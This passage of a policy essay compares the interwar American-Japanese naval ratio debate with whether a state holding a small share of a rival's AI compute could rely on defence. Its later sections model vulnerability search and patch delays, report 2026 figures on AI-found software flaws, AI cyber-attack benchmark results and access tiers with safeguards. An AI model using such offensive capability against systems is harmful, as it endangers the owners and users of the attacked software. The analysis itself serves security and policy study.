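The preferred ranges ran from about 13,000 to 22,000 yards, or 12 to 20 kilometres. The April 1942 line leaves out the five battleships sunk at Pearl Harbor and adds two new ones. The last row applies the American distance rule for a battle 3,000 miles from base. Zimm notes that three of the remaining American ships were too old and worn for the battle line. Without them, the American advantage would fall by about another 15 percent, giving Japan an equal or better chance at some ranges.

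Most of the American treaty fleet's advantage came from numbers. By the square law, with identical ships, a Japanese fleet of 60 would have lost its strength about 2.8 times as fast as an American fleet of 100. The rest of the advantage came from armour. American ships had thick side armour that stopped most Japanese shells at the ranges where the Americans wanted to fight, while the Japanese had strengthened their decks for a battle at longer range.

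Zimm does not calculate a break-even ratio, but the method can also give one. If the treaty fleet had 30 percent less hitting power, its advantage would fall from 4 to 2.8 at the preferred ranges and from 2 to 1.4 at long range. The advantage changes with the square of the ratio. For an even fight, Japan would therefore have needed about 100 percent of American strength at the preferred ranges (60 times the square root of 2.8) but only 71 percent at long range (60 times the square root of 1.4). The same tables could support either parity or the traditional 70 percent, depending on how far apart the fleets fought.

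Japan had the better chance of choosing that distance. The college put the slowest Japanese battleship at 22.5 knots and the slowest American one at 19.6. But few shells hit at long range, and most battleships carried only about 100 rounds for each heavy gun, enough for roughly two hours of firing at 26,000 yards. American officers reasoned that the Japanese would have to come closer to stop the American fleet.

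The results assume good weather and steady shooting. In the college's full games, players often lost 50 to 90 percent of their fire to smoke, turns and other difficulties. American intelligence also underestimated the deck armour of some Japanese ships, by up to three inches in places, which made those ships look weaker at long range than they were.

Fighting Strength left out aircraft, torpedoes, speed, underwater protection, all the smaller ships and chance. Its tables gave average damage, so no single shell could jam a rudder or blow up a magazine, although such explosions had destroyed three British battlecruisers at Jutland. These gaps help explain why the same college calculated an easy American victory in a gun battle but played campaigns that ended with the American fleet crippled. At 60 percent, Japan had too few battleships to win a gun battle, but its submarines and destroyers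 might have made one unnecessary.

### A ratio about to fall

The Japanese navy reached its 70 percent ratio without a treaty granting it. Zimm reports that by 1936 the total tonnage of the American and Japanese fleets was already close to 10:7, because the United States had not built all the cruisers and destroyers the treaties allowed.

Late in 1941 the Japanese navy still put the ratio at about 70 percent, or 75 if it left out ships that were not fit for war. These estimates come from *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, part of a history that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army after the war. The balance in the Pacific looked even better for Japan because some American battleships were in the Atlantic. Japan had ten battleships and believed the Americans had 11 in the Pacific.

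American shipyards were about to change this. Zimm gives the surface warships under construction on 1 December 1941:

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 8 | 4 |
| Aircraft carriers | 5 | 3 |
| Cruisers | 26 | 5 |
| Destroyers | 43 | 9 |
| Total | 82 | 21 |

Japan was building about 26 percent as many ships as the United States. A wider count in Barrett's *An Analysis of the Causal Factors Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building Programs* gives the US Navy 343 warships in commission on 7 December and another 344 under construction.

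The Japanese navy expected the United States to outbuild it. It estimated that the Americans had more than 1.9 million tons of ships under construction or planned, while Japan had less than 320,000 tons. It thought Japan could build at most 300,000 tons a year, even if the whole economy supported shipbuilding, and that the United States could build five or six times as much. Even on the most optimistic view, it expected the ratio to fall to about 50 percent in 1943 and to 30 percent or less in 1944. Its forecast for aircraft was worse, with the Japanese navy receiving 8,000 in 1943 and American factories making 85,000 for the army and navy together.

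The navy reasoned that Japan could hold out with 70 percent of American naval strength but not with 50. On 1 November the navy minister, Shimada Shigetarō, told a conference of government and military leaders that the navy had a very good chance of winning the early operations and the battle against the American fleet "with the present power ratio". He warned that if Japan kept negotiating and the talks failed, it would have to start the war at a great disadvantage. Three days later Nagano, now chief of the naval staff, said that the chances were good if the fighting began in early December.

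The more a government believes that its safety depends on staying above a particular ratio, the more likely this kind of haste becomes. Suppose a staff gives itself a 60 percent chance of winning at a ratio of 70 and a 10 percent chance at 50, and values a settlement as highly as a victory. Waiting while the ratio falls to 50 is then the better choice only if the chance of a settlement is above 56 percent. If the lower ratio would reduce the chance of winning only to 45 percent, a 27 percent chance of a settlement would justify waiting.

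Japan had other reasons for haste besides the ratio. The United States had stopped selling it oil, and Major reports that Japanese stocks were shrinking by 12,000 tons a day. The Americans were also sending bombers and submarines to the Philippines. But oil and the ratio both implied the same date, and the forecasts made it hard to argue that the navy would be safer if it waited.

Both admirals admitted that a good chance of winning the first battle did not mean a good chance of winning the war. Shimada said that the navy could have little confidence of winning if the war went into a third year. Nagano said that Japan had no sure way to force the United States and Britain to give in, and that nobody could tell how things would stand after several years. They had an estimate of the strength needed to win a battle but no comparable estimate for the war that would follow.

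### What the war tested

The war did not test the 60 or 70 percent ratio directly, because Japan began by attacking the American fleet at Hawaii instead of waiting for it in the western Pacific, and the Americans had already dropped the plan to sail straight for Manila. Japanese carrier aircraft sank five of the eight battleships at Pearl Harbor and damaged the other three. The United States had nine more elsewhere and soon repaired the damaged ships, and new ones were entering service.

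By the second half of 1942, according to Zimm, the Americans could have sent fifteen battleships against Japan's eleven, which put the Japanese at 73 percent of American strength. The battle still did not take place. In the first months of the war the Pacific Fleet had only four fast tankers, and the oil stored between Pearl Harbor and Australia would have kept the main battleship force at sea for 29 days at cruising speed, leaving none for the carriers. Distance kept the battle fleet from setting out, rather than weakening it on the way to Japan as the 10 percent rule implied.

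Zimm estimates that if the battleships had gone, the war college's method would have predicted a narrow victory for them near Japan, with losses of 50 to 75 percent. American officers who had trained on such calculations had good reason to wait for more ships.

The Japanese fleet suffered its first great defeat in June 1942 at Midway, northwest of Hawaii, when Japan was the one attacking across an ocean. Japan brought four carriers against three and lost all four. Whether this was a success for a weaker defender depends on what one counts. The Americans had 75 percent as many carriers as Japan but, by Major's count, 145 percent as many aircraft (360, including those on Midway itself, against 248).

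The closest thing to the planned battle came in June 1944, when the Japanese fleet tried to stop the American invasion of the Marianas. The fleets fought near the waters the Japanese navy had chosen before the war, and Japan had nine carriers to the Americans' fifteen, exactly 60 percent. Japan lost three carriers and several hundred aircraft, while the Americans lost no ships. VQR, an American quarterly, described the American force as a battle fleet in everything but name. The force moved among enemy-held islands with a freedom many people had thought no fleet would have again.

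This battle was not a fair test of the old ratio either. Most of Japan's experienced carrier pilots were dead, and their replacements had little training. The step-by-step advance had also given the Americans anchorages in the Marshall Islands, the nearest about 1,000 miles from Saipan, the first of the Marianas they invaded. If that anchorage counts as a full base, the 10 percent rule would give the Americans a strength of 90 against Japan's 60. The result therefore fits the idea that distance weakens an attacker, but it also shows that an attacker with enough time and industry can shorten the distance.

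Fourteen of the fifteen American carriers had entered service since Pearl Harbor. American submarines sank two of the three carriers that Japan lost in the battle, and more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost over the whole war. The capital ship ratio covered a type of ship that did little to decide the outcome of the war. Opposing battleships fired on each other only twice in the Pacific War, off Guadalcanal in 1942 and in the Surigao Strait, in the Philippines, in 1944.

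The planners' defenders can reply that the planners were calculating for the 1920s, when battleships were the strongest warships, aircraft could not yet carry enough bombs far enough to replace them, and the American fleet planned to sail straight for Manila. The war games give this reply some support, because the Americans repeatedly suffered damage they could not repair when they advanced directly against a fleet of roughly the treaty size. On this view, the reasoning was sound, and the mistake was to rely on a figure from 1907 after ships, aircraft and war plans had changed.

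The reply is convincing for a single battle but less so for a war. A fleet far from its docks was at a disadvantage that a smaller fleet near home could exploit, although nobody could show whether the smaller fleet needed to be 50, 60 or 70 percent as large. But Katō Tomosaburō had expected industry to decide any war with the United States, so the Japanese navy could have known before 1942 that a fleet adequate on the first day might be far too small two years later.

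## Whether a state with less compute could rely on a defender's advantage

The argument for 60 percent depended on the American fleet losing strength as it crossed an ocean. Distance does not weaken an AI agent that breaks into computers. Its commands cross the Pacific in a fraction of a second, and it can work from a rented server in the country it is attacking. A state with less compute could therefore hold out only if something other than distance weakened the attacker.

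Most of the evidence concerns attacks on software. A flaw is an error in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as reading private files or taking control of the machine. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the program's makers do not.

### The defender's position in software

A program's maker has its source code, the version that programmers read and edit. An attacker often has only the finished product, which is harder to study. The maker can also patch a flaw permanently, which wastes any work the attacker has put into exploiting it.

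A software patch protects everyone who installs it. If an American company fixes a flaw in the Linux operating system, the update fixes Chinese servers that install it too, whereas American shipbuilding did nothing for Japan's defence. A state with a small share of compute can therefore benefit from other people's searches for flaws. Those searches will not help it with software that only it uses, or with flaws that a rival finds and keeps secret.

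However, an attacker may need only one flaw in the right place, while the defender has to deal with all of them. Patching is also slow, because someone has to write and test the fix, and then every user has to install it. Some factories and hospitals run old equipment whose makers no longer issue patches. And the defender has no advantage in seeing the code of open-source software, since anyone can read it.

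### Effort that helps attack first and defence later

Glaser and Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance for a given level of spending by the defender. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance changes when both sides spend more. They found that in some kinds of conflict, extra spending helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high.

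In their simplest case, an invader can attack at any of ten points along a front, and it needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. At most ten brigades can fight at any one point. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly.

With 10 brigades on each side, the defender has one at every point. The attacker sends all ten to one point, loses two and gets eight through. With 20 on each side, the attacker can strike two points at full strength and gets 12 through. With 50 on each side, the defender has five at every point, and ten attackers can no longer break through anywhere. The defender would be just as safe against 83 brigades, a ratio of 60 percent, because each point has room for only ten attackers. Under the square law, by contrast, adding ships always helped.

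Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-day vulnerabilities. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, each side finds one flaw per unit of effort, and the two searches are independent. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect about 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect about 25, and if each finds all 100, the attacker will have none.

The pattern depends on four conditions. Full coverage of a point must stop an attack there, and the defender must have enough resources to cover every point fully. At lower levels of effort, there must be gaps that the attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and succeed to some degree if it succeeds at one. Software meets these conditions if the number of flaws is finite and the defender can patch every flaw it finds. The ability to patch matters as much as the finite number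 of flaws, and their model assumes it.

### A search with 60 percent of the attacker's effort

The following illustrative model does not come from Garfinkel and Dafoe. In it, the defender puts in 60 percent as much effort as the attacker, and both sides waste some effort finding the same flaws again.

Let x be the attacker's effort, measured so that at x = 1 its search comes across each flaw once on average. Because the search is random, it comes across some flaws several times and misses others. The chance that it misses a given flaw is e^−x, so it finds a share of 1 − e^−x. The defender, searching with effort 0.6x, misses a share of e^−0.6x. If the searches are independent, the share of flaws that only the attacker finds is:

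(1 − e^−x) × e^−0.6x

At x = 1 the attacker finds 63 percent of the flaws and the defender misses 55 percent, so about 35 percent are flaws that only the attacker has found. This is almost exactly the peak for that share. The next table adds a defender at 10 percent, roughly China's ratio in compute, and one at parity.

| Attacker's effort (x) | Known only to the attacker, defender at 10 percent | Defender at 60 percent | Defender at 100 percent |
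|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 29% | 24% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 23% |
| 2 | 71% | 26% | 12% |
| 5 | 60% | 5% | under 1% |
| 10 | 37% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 30 | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |

When both sides search very little, the ratio hardly matters, because the defender finds almost nothing at any of these levels. At x = 5 it matters a great deal. The defender at 10 percent reaches the same 5 percent only after both sides have searched six times as hard, when it too has come across each flaw three times on average. The ratio affects how long the dangerous period lasts, but the final level of safety depends on how thoroughly the defender has searched.

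Leaving five percent of the flaws unfound may still be too many, because in a system with 1,000 flaws the attacker would have 50 to use. The defender has to come across each flaw about seven times on average to bring the expected number left below one. A defender at 60 percent reaches that point when the attacker's effort is about 11.5, and one at 10 percent reaches it when the attacker's effort is about 69.

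The right ratio of the defender's search effort to the attacker's is also uncertain. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in patching as one defender. If all these defenders together searched three times as hard as the attacker, the share of flaws known only to the attacker would peak at about 11 percent. Similar search tools on both sides would also help the defender. If both sides found flaws in exactly the same order, the peak for a defender searching 60 percent as hard as the attacker would fall from 35 percent to about 19 percent.

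### When new flaws keep arriving

Both models assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, programmers add them all the time, so the comforting result at x = 5 no longer holds.

Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a month, and the defender again searches with 60 percent of the attacker's effort. The attacker will find 62.5 percent of the new flaws first, however hard both sides search, as long as the ratio of their efforts stays the same. That gives it 62 or 63 new flaws a month for as long as programmers keep adding them at this rate.

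More effort on both sides still shortens the time that each flaw stays useful. If the attacker comes across each flaw once a month on average, the defender takes an average of 1.67 months to find a flaw that the attacker already has. At 62.5 flaws a month that the attacker finds first, the attacker has about 104 usable flaws at any time. Ten times as much effort on both sides would cut that to about 10.

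But this assumes the defender patches a flaw immediately after finding it. The last column of the next table allows two months for the patch to reach users.

| Times a month the attacker comes across each flaw | Usable flaws, instant patching | Usable flaws, two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,042 | 1,174 |
| 1 | 104 | 272 |
| 10 | 10 | 207 |
| 100 | 1 | 201 |

With the delay, the number of open flaws never falls below 200, which is how many programmers add in two months. A defender with unlimited compute for searching would still have about 200 open flaws, and it would gain more from halving the delay than from searching further.

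AI may also raise the number of new flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that about 44 percent of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security risk, and that AI-written patches can introduce risks too. If new flaws increase in proportion to both sides' search effort, the attacker's stock of flaws stays the same size even with instant patching. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence would win decisively only if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

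### Flaws found and flaws patched in 2026

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could search their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. By October the company had put the partners' total for April to July at 129,000 or more, based on a survey of only some of them.

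Patching was much slower. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes counts of what happens to its reports. The May figures come from Openwall (2026), a security site that copied them at the time, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
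| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, and the software's maintainers patched about 100. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports came in. Outside security firms had not yet reviewed another 30,000 or so possible flaws. Anthropic describes this human review as the slowest step before a report goes out, and notes that users may not have installed the patches that exist.

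Critics think the programme has achieved less than these numbers suggest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier also complained about missing details. Each false alarm takes up maintainers' time, which defenders are already short of.

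The public counts may also understate how well defenders are doing. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that they cover only open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own programs quietly, so outsiders can't tell how quickly they do it. These companies should have the largest advantage of any defenders, since they own the code and control the updates.

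VulnCheck also reports that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The figure is weak evidence either way, because it covers flaws that a defender has found and so leaves out zero days, which defenders have by definition missed.

Researchers can more easily study whether different searchers find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in Anthropic's public record in early September and 1,670 in early November. VulnCheck argues that the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, likewise expects more cases that involve several parties at once, as people using AI examine the same basic code. Such overlap would help defenders. But Anthropic updates the record in large batches, so part of the increase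 may be due to the timing of updates, and the duplicates do not measure how often an attacker had found the same flaw.

### First access and the case of HAWK

Early access gives a defender time to search for vulnerabilities before attackers have an equally good model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. In October the company set up access tiers with different safeguards. The Hacker News describes a test of these tiers on 50 cyber tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Users with no special access could not get past the first prompt on any task. The safeguards blocked 46 of the tasks in the tier for defensive work and none in the tier for authorised test attacks, where the model completed 34. A developer can also sell the results of a search without giving the customer the model. SecurityWeek reports such a service, in which a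 stronger model, Mythos 5, scans code the customer owns.

The head start is fairly short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. At 100 patches a month, a defender could make 400 to 700 patches in four to seven months.

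Early access to models may put a state with less compute at a disadvantage. The company that trains the strongest model decides who gets it first, and its own government can influence that decision. A Chinese bank cannot count on an American company for early access to a model that American agencies might already be using. China has capable models of its own, but AISI and its American counterpart found that one of them, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The side with more compute is therefore likely to get the strongest models first, for both attack and defence.

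The advantage is greatest when the defender can search for flaws before anyone depends on the system. HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message), was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that halved its effective key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

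For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected computation needed to break a key by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring their security would have meant doubling the key size and losing much of what made the scheme attractive. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the result on 28 July. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the designers then withdrew the scheme. HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody had to replace any equipment.

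If the same discovery had come five years after adoption, banks, phone makers and governments might have had to replace signatures across millions of devices. An attacker who made the discovery would have had no reason to tell the designers. Any state could afford a search of this kind at $100,000, whatever its share of compute. Checking the result can take longer than finding it. In a separate project, the model took a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the improvement was real.

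### What more compute gives an attacker

AISI has also measured how much better models get at attacking when they can use more compute on each attempt. It measures that compute in tokens, the short-word-sized pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI, found that each doubling of the tokens allowed added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so equal gains take more and more tokens. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens added four points, the next four would take another 10 million and the four after that another 20 million.

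Most of the tests still showed gains at the largest token budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave ten models up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 short hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at the limit. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. Of the other two, Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score and the oldest model at a low one.

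Performance improved with both larger token budgets and better models. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance on the company network by up to 59 percent. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026. The models did much worse on a simulated industrial control system, where the most recent ones averaged fewer than 2 of 7 steps.

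These results allow a rough estimate of how much a smaller budget shortens the tasks a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that models complete four times out of five. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. If each doubling of the budget lengthens the tasks by the same proportion, a side with 60 percent of its rival's budget per attempt can complete tasks about 72 percent as long, and a side with a tenth of the budget can complete tasks about 22 percent as long.

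AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and it later found a trend about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget. At those rates, a side with 60 percent of its rival's compute per attempt would be roughly one and a half to two months behind, and a side with a tenth would be six to ten months behind. This conversion is not AISI's, and it assumes that both sides have equally good models.

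But a national shortage of compute would rarely limit a single attempt so tightly. An average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 in AISI's tests, and none cost as much as $60. A state with a tenth of its rival's compute can easily pay for that. Its smaller share limits how many systems it can attack or search at once, so it could match its rival on the few targets it cared about most but not on every target. The shortage is worse for a defender, because it has to search everything the attacker might choose.

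### Whether a defended network can take the ocean's place

In most serious attacks, the attacker has to break in and then move through the network from machine to machine, and each step can fail. This repeated risk of failure is the closest thing in cyber attack to the naval distance penalty.

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in AISI's company network, and every step has to work the first time. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 19 percent of the time. If the defender can reduce the chance at each step to 90 percent, the attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. But if the attacker can try every step twice, the chance at each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, and the whole attack succeeds about 72 percent of the time.

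An attacker with plenty of compute can make those extra tries, so a long chain of steps protects a defender only if failed tries set the attacker back. Alarms make this possible, because a defender that notices the first failure can disconnect the machine, and the attacker may not get a second try. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six leading AI systems on simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The systems completed a fair number of realistic attack tasks, but often failed in long sequences, set off decoy machines placed to catch intruders, and left warning signs when the network had defences.

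This is better evidence of a defender's advantage than the tests of single flaws, but it will probably be out of date soon. The average number of steps that models completed in AISI's test rose more than fivefold in eighteen months, and later models have completed the whole simulation. A newer model might learn to avoid decoys. Nobody has measured how an AI attacker fares against a defender with 60 percent of its compute, or 10 percent, while both sides are active, so there is no figure for cyber attack like the navies' three-to-two rule.

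### Biological defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later research, but their conditions help show why such attacks might be harder to defend against than attacks on software. A defender can patch software by sending out an update, but a vaccine may only partly protect some people, and others will not take it, so full coverage is difficult to reach.

The delays are also longer, and compute shortens only some of them. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, after months of trials. More compute might have shortened the design stage, which was already the quickest, but it could not have shown how thousands of volunteers would respond. A state with a small share of compute but good factories, stockpiles and health services might be better protected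 than one with a large share of compute that lacks them.

The research from 2026 is mostly about keeping dangerous tools away from attackers. In October, AISI reported that developers could make an open-weight protein model less dangerous by removing selected data before training. This did little damage to the model's other abilities, but further training might undo the protection. Results like this are relevant to how easily an attacker could get help, but they do not measure how much compute a defender needs.

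### Missiles, drones and the return of distance

AI could help engineers design better weapons and let one operator control many of them, but a physical attack still has to reach its target. Fuel and batteries limit how far drones can travel, and the smaller ones have to be launched nearby. An attacker that brings them across an ocean needs ships or bases, which the defender can strike. Against physical attacks, distance therefore still gives a state with less compute some of the protection that Japan counted on.

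A state that relies on defence may not benefit when both sides spend more, however. In a missile-defence model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, a defender fires a fixed number of interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting. If the defender fires two per missile and each has a 70 percent chance, 9 out of 100 missiles get through. If both sides have ten times as many weapons, 90 out of 1,000 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it unlikely that a defender could put up enough interceptors to close off every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way, so more weapons on both sides keep helping the attacker.

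Swarms of small drones might be different, because defending drones could hover near the target, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Enough of them might fill the air around the target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. Even then, the defender's safety would depend on how many drones it could build and keep in the air. Compute could improve the drones' design and guidance, but a state with 60 percent of its rival's compute might have twice as many drone factories as its rival or half as many.

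## Whether some fixed amount of compute is enough

Even without a defender's advantage, a state with few chips could be safe if its essential tasks needed only a fixed amount of compute. A rival could then double its own compute without making that state less safe, much as a larger Soviet arsenal did not change how many warheads the United States had to deliver.

### Tasks that might need a fixed amount

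Public services are the plainest case, since a tax office's returns get no harder to read when another country trains a better model.

A state checking its own software has to find whatever flaws an attacker could find. Suppose it has patched all 100 flaws that current models can recognise in its payment system. If a rival then trains a model that can recognise 30 more, the state is exposed to those 30, even though neither its software nor its compute has changed. Searching longer with the old model won't help if that model can't recognise them.

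The compute a state needs for military analysis depends on what its rival builds and hides. A state that counts the ships in a rival's ports every day needs a fixed amount of compute only while the ports stay the same and the ships stay visible. Decoys make each image harder to read, and new drones add more objects to track. The state may also need more compute to plan quickly, since a plan that takes a day to produce is of little use if the rival acts within an hour.

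The same work can also have a fixed or an open-ended requirement, depending on what the user wants from it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. The success rate cannot pass 100 percent, so better models eventually stop making much difference. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, which has no obvious limit.

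Fogelson and colleagues prove that if a measure of performance has a ceiling, a developer on a constant budget eventually catches up on that measure, even with a rival whose spending grows exponentially. The proof assumes that better chips and methods keep reaching both developers. Without a ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself hardly grows. In chess, performance against humans has reached a ceiling, since a cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion, but a larger computer may still beat the smartphone.

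They think some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, have a threshold. Once a model can do that reliably, further improvement may matter little. The number of targets an attacker can hit and the ability to adapt to an active defender have no such threshold.

### Diminishing returns from training

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Developers measure its error, called the loss, by how little probability it gave to the token that actually came. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate this error to compute:

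loss = L₀ + A × C^−α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants. L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error is reducible. A developer with a share s of its rival's compute and equally good methods has s^−α times the rival's reducible error.

The exponent α determines how much a smaller share of compute raises a developer's reducible error. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives 0.057 for the 2020 scaling laws and uses 0.155, from 2022 research, in its own calculations. The table shows the increase in error when α is 0.05, a round number close to the 2020 value, and when it is 0.155.

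| Share of the rival's training compute | Extra reducible error, exponent 0.05 | Extra reducible error, exponent 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 60 percent | 2.6% | 8.2% |
| 14 percent | 10% | 36% |
| 7 percent | 14% | 51% |

Halving the reducible error would take about a million times as much compute under the early exponent, and still roughly 90 times as much under the later one.

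The difference looks even smaller in the total loss. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model trained with 10^25 operations has a loss of about 1.84. With 60 percent of that compute the loss is 1.85, and with 7 percent it is 1.92, only 4 percent higher than with the full amount.

Scaling laws of this kind describe how a model learns to imitate a fixed body of text, which is still a large part of training. But developers increasingly also train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for this training, because a model that practises can go beyond what people have written.

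Even where these laws hold, a developer on a constant budget may wait a long time to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues model a developer that always spends $1,000 while its rival's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. The gap in loss between the two widens before it narrows. They estimate that the gap peaks after about ten years with the early exponent, and their formula gives a peak after a little over three years with the later one.

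### Why small differences in error can matter

Two models can have nearly the same average error and still differ greatly in one skill. Few tokens in ordinary text require arithmetic, so learning to add lowers a model's average error only slightly, but the model can then do sums that another can't.

Small errors also build up over long tasks. Suppose the leader's model fails at 1 percent of steps, every step has to succeed, and the error per step rises in proportion to the reducible error at the later exponent. The chance of finishing is then:

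| Share of the leader's training compute | Error per step | Task of 50 steps | Task of 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.00% | 61% | 4.9% |
| 60 percent | 1.08% | 58% | 3.8% |
| 7 percent | 1.51% | 47% | 1.0% |

At 300 steps, the leader finishes nearly five times as often as a developer with 7 percent of its compute, but still only slightly more often than one with 60 percent.

Whether the gap seems to grow or shrink over time depends on the measure. On these assumptions, a developer that stays at 60 percent can always do tasks about 92 percent as long as the leader's. When the leader can do 10-hour tasks, the other developer can do 9.2-hour tasks, a gap of 0.8 hours. When the leader can do 1,000-hour tasks, the gap is about 80 hours. But by then both developers will almost always succeed at a one-hour task, so the gap in their success rates on that task will be close to zero.

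Fogelson and colleagues found the same pattern using estimates from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. They compared leading models with those of a hypothetical developer following the same trend more slowly. The gap in task length kept widening, but the gap in success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours eventually closed.

A small advantage can also decide a direct contest. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a race, which a slightly faster runner may win nearly every time. In some games the advantage fades as both players approach perfect play, but war and espionage have no known perfect play.

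### Running more copies

The returns to compute diminish much less when a state uses it to run more copies of a model than when it uses it to train one. At a share of 7 percent, a model the state trains itself has about 50 percent more reducible error than its rival's, but the state can run only a fourteenth as many copies.

The tax office has no use for extra copies once the existing ones have read every return. Extra copies remain useful for searching a large body of software, where each can search a different program. More attempts at a single problem are worth less, because the chance of solving it cannot exceed 100 percent. Fogelson and colleagues leave open the economic value of a growing number of tasks, and expect it to differ between industries.

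The cost of running a given model also falls over time. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of 9-fold a year, the slowest of those they consulted. A state with a fixed budget can soon run a model that it could not afford to run today, if it can get access to the model. It will be able to afford to run a model for the tax office's work long before it can afford to train the best models.

The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much compute a whole country needs. It adds up the work that China's AI industry does and concludes that this work takes about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague's count of Chinese, imported and smuggled chips, with an allowance for rented Western compute, came to about 2.7 million.

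The close match doesn't show that China has enough, because companies can run only the work they have chips for. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article by a writer who toured several Chinese AI companies, reports that shortages are holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

### Converting a share into a time lag

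Because compute grows quickly, a smaller share can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose both sides' compute grows by a factor of g each year, so that the follower keeps a constant share s. The follower reaches the leader's present amount after T years, when s × g^T = 1. Therefore:

T = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

At 2.5-fold growth, close to the recent rate, a 60 percent share means a lag of 0.51 / 0.92, or 0.56 years.

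| Share | Growth of 1.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 10.6 months | 4.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 60 percent | 15.1 months | 6.7 months | 3.8 months |
| 14 percent | 4.8 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 7 percent | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

At the current pace of growth in compute, the difference between 60 and 70 percent that the Japanese and American navies argued over would equal two months of growth. China's estimated range of 7 to 14 percent equals a lag of between two and three years.

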